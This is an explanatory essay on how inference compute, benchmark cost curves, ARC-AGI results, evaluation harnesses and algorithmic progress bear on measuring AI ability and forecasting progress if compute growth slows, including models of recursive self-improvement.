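Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a hard question can take ten or a hundred times as much compute as a quick reply. Users can often choose how much compute the model uses, so it has a separate test score for each level of compute.

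### Spending more compute on one question

Reasoning models usually use more compute by writing a longer chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem. A chain ten times as long takes at least ten times the compute. The extra text lets the model split a problem into steps, check a result and go back after a mistake. Developers teach this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

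A program can also ask the model the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. This helps only when there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

Without a checker, the program can take a vote and return the most frequent answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five lowers that to 32%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, but a model that misreads a question will often misread it the same way again.

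OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that price, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, a chain of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents, and a vote among 25 such chains costs $5, a thousand times as much as the short answer.

### A curve instead of a score

A graph can show the score on the vertical axis and the cost per question on the horizontal axis, with each step to the right multiplying the cost by ten. Running one model at several reasoning settings gives several points, and the line through them usually rises and then flattens. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects its points this way. Paying for more reasoning moves a user to the right along the line, while a better method moves the whole line up and to the left. If cost is proportional to compute, the size of the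 horizontal shift is a compute-equivalent gain for inference.

If an old model scores 50% at 10 cents and a new one scores 70% at $1, the new one may be better at every price, or its developer may just have paid for more reasoning. Those two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, someone has to run the old model at $1.

Two models are easier to compare when they have the same score. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra on its index of many tests, at about 15% of the cost per task. On a separate coding index, however, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, so a new release can do better on some tests and worse on others. Prices also include profit, so a seller can lower them without any technical improvement.

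### How much came from longer answers

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates o1's compute-equivalent gain in training over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o:

1. Take OpenAI's non-reasoning models and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a test score from training compute.
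2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide this by the compute that went into the non-reasoning model.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the result for o1 was about 9. Other tests and pairs of models gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so this was a large algorithmic gain. But about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken.

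The factor of 10 leaves out the compute used for longer answers. As in the board game Hex, compute at the time of use was replacing compute in training. To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 can run with its extended thinking on or off. Moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off contributed roughly a factor of 3, and turning thinking on contributed about the same. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the factor attributed to training includes some of the effect of longer answers.

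The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in October 2025 with the same data. Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it Claude 3.5 fell at its own length. That gap is the gain from training alone, and the rest came from writing more:

| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
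| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

We can express the training gain in the first row as a multiple of inference compute. On MATH, answers up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 5.7 points per doubling in length. For someone paying per answer, the 6 points from training alone were therefore equivalent to about twice the inference compute. This is far less than the factor of 10 in training compute that Ho and Berg found for reasoning as a whole.

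However, Ord's shares depend on the order of counting. He counts the gain from training first, at the old answer length, and then the gain from longer answers. But Claude 3.5 had not learned to use an answer 30 times as long. Suppose it would have gained nothing from the extra tokens. Then counting length first would credit length with 0 points on MATH and training with all 34. The Shapley average of the two orders gives training 20 points and length 14, or 59% and 41%. Under the same assumption, training gets 69% on GPQA Diamond and 54% on Mock AIME. Running Claude 3.5 with forced long answers would measure how much it actually gains from them. Ord's practical point holds either way, because the developer pays for training once, while somebody pays for the longer answers every time.

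Reasoning training also used unusually little compute at the start. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI increased that compute about tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and such increases were likely to reach the limit of total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, a developer can't expand reasoning training much faster than its total training compute.

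### The falling price of a fixed score

For users, the price of an answer matters more than the compute behind it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. This makes a model that writes long answers count as expensive even if each token is cheap. They then fitted

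log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂ × (date)

where β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a fixed score. The main analysis keeps only models that offered a better score or a lower price than everything before them.

For GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year across all such models and 4.6-fold among those whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to a downloadable model, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it, so Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. They then divide 4.6 by 1.43 for cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, their figures divide the annual fall as follows:

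| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Better methods | 3.2× (70%) | 3.3× (48%) |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× (21%) | 1.43× (15%) |
| Competition | 1.15× (9%) | 2.5× (37%) |

The estimated gain from methods depends little on the hardware correction and much more on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the study they cite reports performance per dollar rising by 30%, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the gain from methods on GPQA Diamond to 3.5. When Gundlach and colleagues include every downloadable model, the price falls only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than hardware costs, so methods appear to get slightly worse. They argue that many of those models were built for other purposes, such as speed. The rate at which the price falls also depends on the score,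 from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest.

In the same data, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year among the best-value models but by only 0.68 when the price was held fixed, so about half of the apparent progress went along with more expensive answers. Holding the price fixed made less difference on Mock AIME, where the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The best available ability thus became more expensive even though any given level of ability became much cheaper. Film studios still wait a day for a frame for the same reason, despite having faster computers.

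### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A cost curve compares programs by what they achieve for the money. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a known task, however great, is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet objects to how much a program has to be told or shown, whereas McCarthy had objected to how much computation Deep Blue needed.

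The argument starts from an extreme case, a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and repeats the stored action. With enough stored situations, it could beat any human player, but it would be useless in any other game. More data would raise its score without making it any better at handling something new. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, had a similar weakness. It played with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

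Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that a learner can't get from its training and its starting knowledge. Experience counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. A slow learner that has to see the same lesson many times accumulates more of it.

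Suppose two programs reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 4.9 and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1. Unlimited training lowers the score because it increases the experience in the denominator and, if it covers nearly every situation in the test, reduces the difficulty in the numerator towards zero.

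People judge each other's intelligence by their skills, and Chollet thinks this is reasonable. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would also work elsewhere. But a chess program may rely on a method that works only for chess.

Chollet's formula does not include compute, so a program that learned a new game from three examples by testing a trillion possible explanations would score very well. Chollet mentions that others might factor in computation, time and energy, but he considered efficient use of information the most useful target for research at the time.

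### Objections to the definition

One objection is that a program that finds a tumour or proves a theorem is just as useful if it trained on a million examples. Chollet partly accepts this, since he considers skill the right measure when the task is exactly what we want done, but not when the program must cope with situations its developers did not foresee. However, training that covers enough tasks leaves fewer unforeseen situations, and the definition does not count that as an improvement. A forecaster who wants to know which jobs a program can do next year needs the curve of skill against cost at least as much as a measure of learning efficiency.

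Chollet's formula also depends on the choice of programming language, because it measures the information in a solution by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching languages can add a constant to that length. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that this constant can make an easy task look almost maximally difficult. If a task's difficulty is 1/100 in one language and another language adds a million to both numbers, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Fixing one language would avoid this, but no program can compute the shortest length in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. Gurevich concludes that the formula is better taken as inspiration than literally.

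Gurevich also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, and notes that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. One possible answer is that programs with higher scores adapt better to new work. That claim is testable, but testing it requires a practical test of learning instead of the formula.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

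Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of small puzzles with coloured grids. Each shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to require only what people know from early childhood, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. Because each puzzle has its own rule, practice on one should help little with another.

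In December 2024, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the cost of the higher setting as about $3,000 per task. The model and method were the same at both settings, so the gain of about 12 points came from the extra compute. Each doubling added about 1.6 points, and the full increase roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The lower score is better evidence of what had improved since earlier models.

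ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, now shows cost next to every score and holds a contest that limits compute to $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each, according to its leaderboard. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning program of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

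If the limit was similar in both years, little of this rise can have come from more inference compute. The limit doesn't cover training, though, so contestants could still have used more compute to prepare their programs. A network with 76 million parameters, which its developers trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which makes it harder to credit the whole rise to large models.

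### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The program receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but it has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the score compares the number of actions a program takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A program scores 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, and very little if it presses buttons at random until it wins.

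Counting actions measures experience directly, so this score comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles does. But it covers only experience within the game, not the prior knowledge the model gained in training. The model can also think for any length of time between actions, so it can use more compute to get by with less experience, as EfficientZero did on Atari games. Scores here should therefore also be reported with their cost.

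The first results were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. One common failure was that a model correctly saw what an action did on the screen but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores, at six levels of reasoning effort and with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its choices. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and shortens old parts of the conversation:

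| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, going from the medium to the maximum setting raises the score by 24 points and cuts the cost by 46%. The cost falls probably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves, and every move costs money because the model has to reread its notes and the screen. The cost curve for a game has to use the total cost, since the cost per move would make the best setting look like the most expensive one.

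At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 36 points and cuts the cost by a third. The model is the same in both runs, so the improvement comes from the surrounding software and whatever training taught the model to use its preserved reasoning.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by players who completed it, drawn from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

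Comparing a program's cost with a person's is harder. Participants received about $12.78 per game attempted, mostly for their time. The energy their brains used per game would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity. These figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, so whether a program is cheaper than a person can depend on which figure we use.

### One model, several harnesses

By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The scores that Faisal reports for two models form a small crossover table:

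| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The models' scores differ by 20.5 points with the Standard harness and 2.5 with the Provider Adapter. The gap is smaller with the Provider Adapter partly because scores can't exceed 100%. The Standard harness is also the same for every model, while the Provider Adapter uses features that each company designed for its own models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

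A poor harness can hide an ability a model already has. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes its surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on puzzle games after solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Preserving the model's reasoning and shortening old conversation tripled its score. Zeng and colleagues used a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests them against everything it has seen and plans its moves inside that program. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%.

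The 95% score reflects more than the harness. Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they build their software, but not the semi-private games behind ARC Prize's official scores. Still, the improvement from 13% to 95% is probably much too large to come from reruns alone.

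### Language models playing Pokémon

Pokémon became a popular test of language models in 2025, and the harnesses differed even more. In these games, the player explores a large map, trains creatures and defeats eight gym leaders to win badges. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges. Its harness provided images of the screen, button controls, written notes and a tool for walking to a chosen spot. A few months later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on an independent developer's livestream. Its harness also kept a text map of the places it had visited and let the model call other copies of itself that were instructed to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

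The map alone could account for a lot of the difference. A model that forgets which corridors it has tried can walk in circles for hours, and a map lets it look up where it has been instead of having to remember. So we can't tell from these two runs how much better Gemini was at playing. Finishing the game has also become less informative as models have improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten *Pokémon FireRed* when it scored below 8% on ARC-AGI-3.

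A controlled comparison would run each model with each harness, from the same saved game and with the same limits on actions and spending. It would need several runs per combination, because one lucky battle can save hours of play. The developers could not change the harness during a run, because each fix for a place where the model got stuck would add human knowledge of the game. Removing the map, the notes and the helper copies one at a time would show how much each helped each model. The experimenters should record the number of actions, tokens and dollars at every badge, so that a slow, cheap run and a quick, expensive one both appear as points on a curve.

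Even this would not control for prior knowledge, since a model may have learned the route from the many Pokémon guides on the web. The experimenters could rearrange the map and change which attacks work against which creatures, then compare the results with those from the original game. A model that relied on the guides would need many more actions in the altered version, while one that learned mainly by playing would need about the same number in both.

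## Forecasts if the growth of compute slows

Researchers can run controlled comparisons, such as testing each model with each harness, only on programs that already exist. A forecast has to cover conditions that nobody has observed, and for language models the most important is a slowdown in the growth of compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits on this growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. How much a slowdown would matter depends on whether better methods keep producing gains without more compute.

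### Two models that agree until compute stops growing

The usual model is

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and C is capability (not compute, as in earlier formulas). Researchers measure C and T and calculate A as whatever is left over. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T, because above that point the training runs are too small to benefit from them. C = A × T is the product model, and C = min(A, T) × T is the capped model.

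Suppose A and T both start at 1, and for five years A triples and T quadruples each year. A reaches 243 and T reaches 1,024. Because A never exceeds T, both models give a capability of 243 × 1,024, or about 249,000. They also agree in every earlier year, so nobody could tell which model is right from records of capability and compute over those five years.

Then T stops growing. In the product model, capability still triples every year, so after five more years it is 243 times higher. In the capped model, A reaches T after 1.3 years. Capability has by then risen by another factor of 1,024/243, or 4.2, and better algorithms can't raise it further.

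The 1.3-year figure depends on the starting values. If T had started at 2 instead of 1, capability would have grown at the same rate in the past, but the standstill would come about 7.6 months later. Even someone who knew that the capped model was correct could not work out the date from past growth.

Retraining a new method on a small budget can distinguish the models. With A = 243 and T = 10, the product model predicts a compute-equivalent gain of 243 over the original method, while the capped model predicts a gain of only 10. The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that real methods fall between the two models. The estimated gain over old recipes rises from perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 3,360× at 2023 budgets, a 168-fold rise while compute increases 1.3 million-fold. The product model implies no rise, and the capped model implies a rise in proportion to compute until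 the gain reaches A.

### Progress at a fixed budget

Forethought used these experiments to estimate how fast methods would have improved if compute had not grown. With compute growing as it did, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400×, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the measured progress therefore depended on larger training runs.

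Forethought's figures come from the first version of the experiments, which gave about twice the total gain of the current version, so the comparison would probably change with the current results. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Forethought notes that without this switch, the doubling time at a fixed budget would be far longer than 13 months.

Some evidence suggests faster progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which they attribute to algorithms. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing. Byrnes broke down a similar fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 and attributed a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. If the 700-fold figure also includes a factor of 6 from hardware, methods still improved about 117-fold,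 doubling roughly every year. Better training data could explain the difference from Forethought's estimate, because Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed.

Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. No experiment has yet measured how this gain changes with compute.

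How fast algorithms improve matters for regulation. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that they become three times as efficient each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match one that used 243 times as much compute with today's algorithms. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the factor would be about 25, and the limit could stay effective for longer without restrictions on research.

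Forethought is more doubtful about the AI 2040 plan, which would slow algorithmic research while training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP, because larger runs make it easier to notice methods whose benefits grow with scale. If a well-built transformer is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at some scale, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, and researchers would be unlikely to miss it. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers with little compute may test an excellent method and see almost no benefit.

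### When new methods need experiments

Compute can also limit progress because researchers need it to find new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, keep the product model but assume that A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

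If E stops growing, A still improves, but more and more slowly. With β = 1, it rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. Continuing the example above, with A growing threefold a year when compute stops, capability rises by these factors:

| Years after compute stops growing | Product model | Capped model | Product model with experiments limited by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
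| 1 | 3× | 3× | 2.1× |
| 2 | 9× | 4.2× | 3.2× |
| 5 | 243× | 4.2× | 6.5× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 4.2× | 12× |

Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

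The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections for future compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems are then projected to complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. It is longer because systems can currently complete only shorter tasks at that success rate, so more of the growth in task length has to happen after the slowdown.

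Such dates are very sensitive to the growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. A horizon of one month of work is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. At half the growth rate, it would take 9.6 years. METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up for part of the slowdown. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such investment makes up for less. Even when they add human researchers to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

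The evidence for the model supports only one of its two links, the one from training compute to capability. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. This comparison doesn't test the other link, from experimental compute to new methods, which Whitfill and colleagues assume. Past growth can't test it either, because compute and methods improved together, as in weather forecasting.

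The line also flattened slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for a curve, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. However, the growth they treat as constant has sped up. In METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli cites, the doubling time has been 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days over 2019–2025. The forecast dates may therefore be too late even if compute slows as projected.

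### Whether researchers would find other methods

Cunningham and colleagues give another explanation for why so many past methods depend on scale: researchers were looking for such methods. A company that expects several times as much compute next year has little reason to search for methods that work best with a fixed amount. It also can't verify a method that would help only with far more compute than it has. If compute stopped growing, researchers might try to get more from small training runs, as many university groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change, because the direction of research depends on what is scarce.

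KataGo is an encouraging example of better algorithms reducing the need for compute, since it needed about a fiftieth of a rival Go program's training compute. But it improved on a method that was only about two years old, so many easy savings may have remained, and later ones could be harder to find.

Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past progress a weaker guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. Each increase in compute may open up a new set of possible methods, and nobody knows how many of them are useful. If compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP, researchers might have far more left to discover at that scale than they would if it stopped today.

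### AI systems that do AI research

These models also apply if AI systems take over much of AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the methods used to build their successors, and progress keeps accelerating even though compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Forecasters often summarise the chances of this with r, the returns to research, defined so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

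In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho argues that these estimates need two corrections in opposite directions. They use a threefold yearly improvement in software, while Ho's best guess is tenfold. Since r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, the higher rate alone would multiply r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. But the estimates also count gains from using existing methods in larger training runs as results of research. If those gains made up half of the progress, as in Forethought's comparison, correcting for them would halve r, and the two corrections would nearly cancel.

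Ho thinks the limit on training compute makes an explosion less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Automated researchers might find many methods that help at any scale, or a few that get much more from existing budgets. They might also build better training data and practice problems, which may depend less on compute. Ho suspects that such large gains are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues' point about incentives partly counters this, because people may not have looked very hard while compute was growing. Ho still gives a roughly 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in one year.

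Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI systems would have to help. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

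Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity from a model that arrived after about 16 points of progress on the index. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

The value of 6.5 depends on the product model. Cunningham and colleagues took it from the effect of extra training compute, assuming that a better algorithm has the same effect. In the capped model, once A exceeds T, a better algorithm adds nothing to capability. The third number is then zero, and help from AI systems cannot sustain an acceleration until training compute grows.

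Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much research they do per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both to grow fast enough relative to research effort.

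Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. Both did in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over plausible ranges, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

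Tadepalli estimates returns by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, in natural logarithms, by research growth of 0.86. Forethought's 13-month doubling time corresponds to efficiency growth of 0.64 a year, which gives returns of 0.74, too low for an explosion. Tadepalli's average includes an even lower growth figure of 0.09, taken from the older version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. That figure covers only the part of progress that does not depend on scale, and using it alone would give returns of only 0.1.

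But Tadepalli's model depends on how efficiently AI systems run, and scale dependence in training may not apply to running them. The estimate based on the falling price of using AI models is 1.17, which gives returns of 1.36. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop an explosion.

### Separating AI help from extra compute

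OpenAI's figures on its own research combine the effects of AI help and extra compute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Researchers were using OpenAI's coding agent more by then, but they also had more compute.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking AI systems to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen and so could not recall. Repeating the test with different amounts of compute would help show whether a poor result came from a lack of good ideas or from too little compute to test them.

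METR has varied the budget on a narrower task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. More compute would not have helped the agents much, at least on this task.

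Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper version would ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone raised progress by 10%, doubling the compute alone by 20%, and doubling both by 90%, automated researchers would add little while compute stayed fixed. If doubling the researchers alone raised progress by 70%, slower growth in compute would hinder progress much less.
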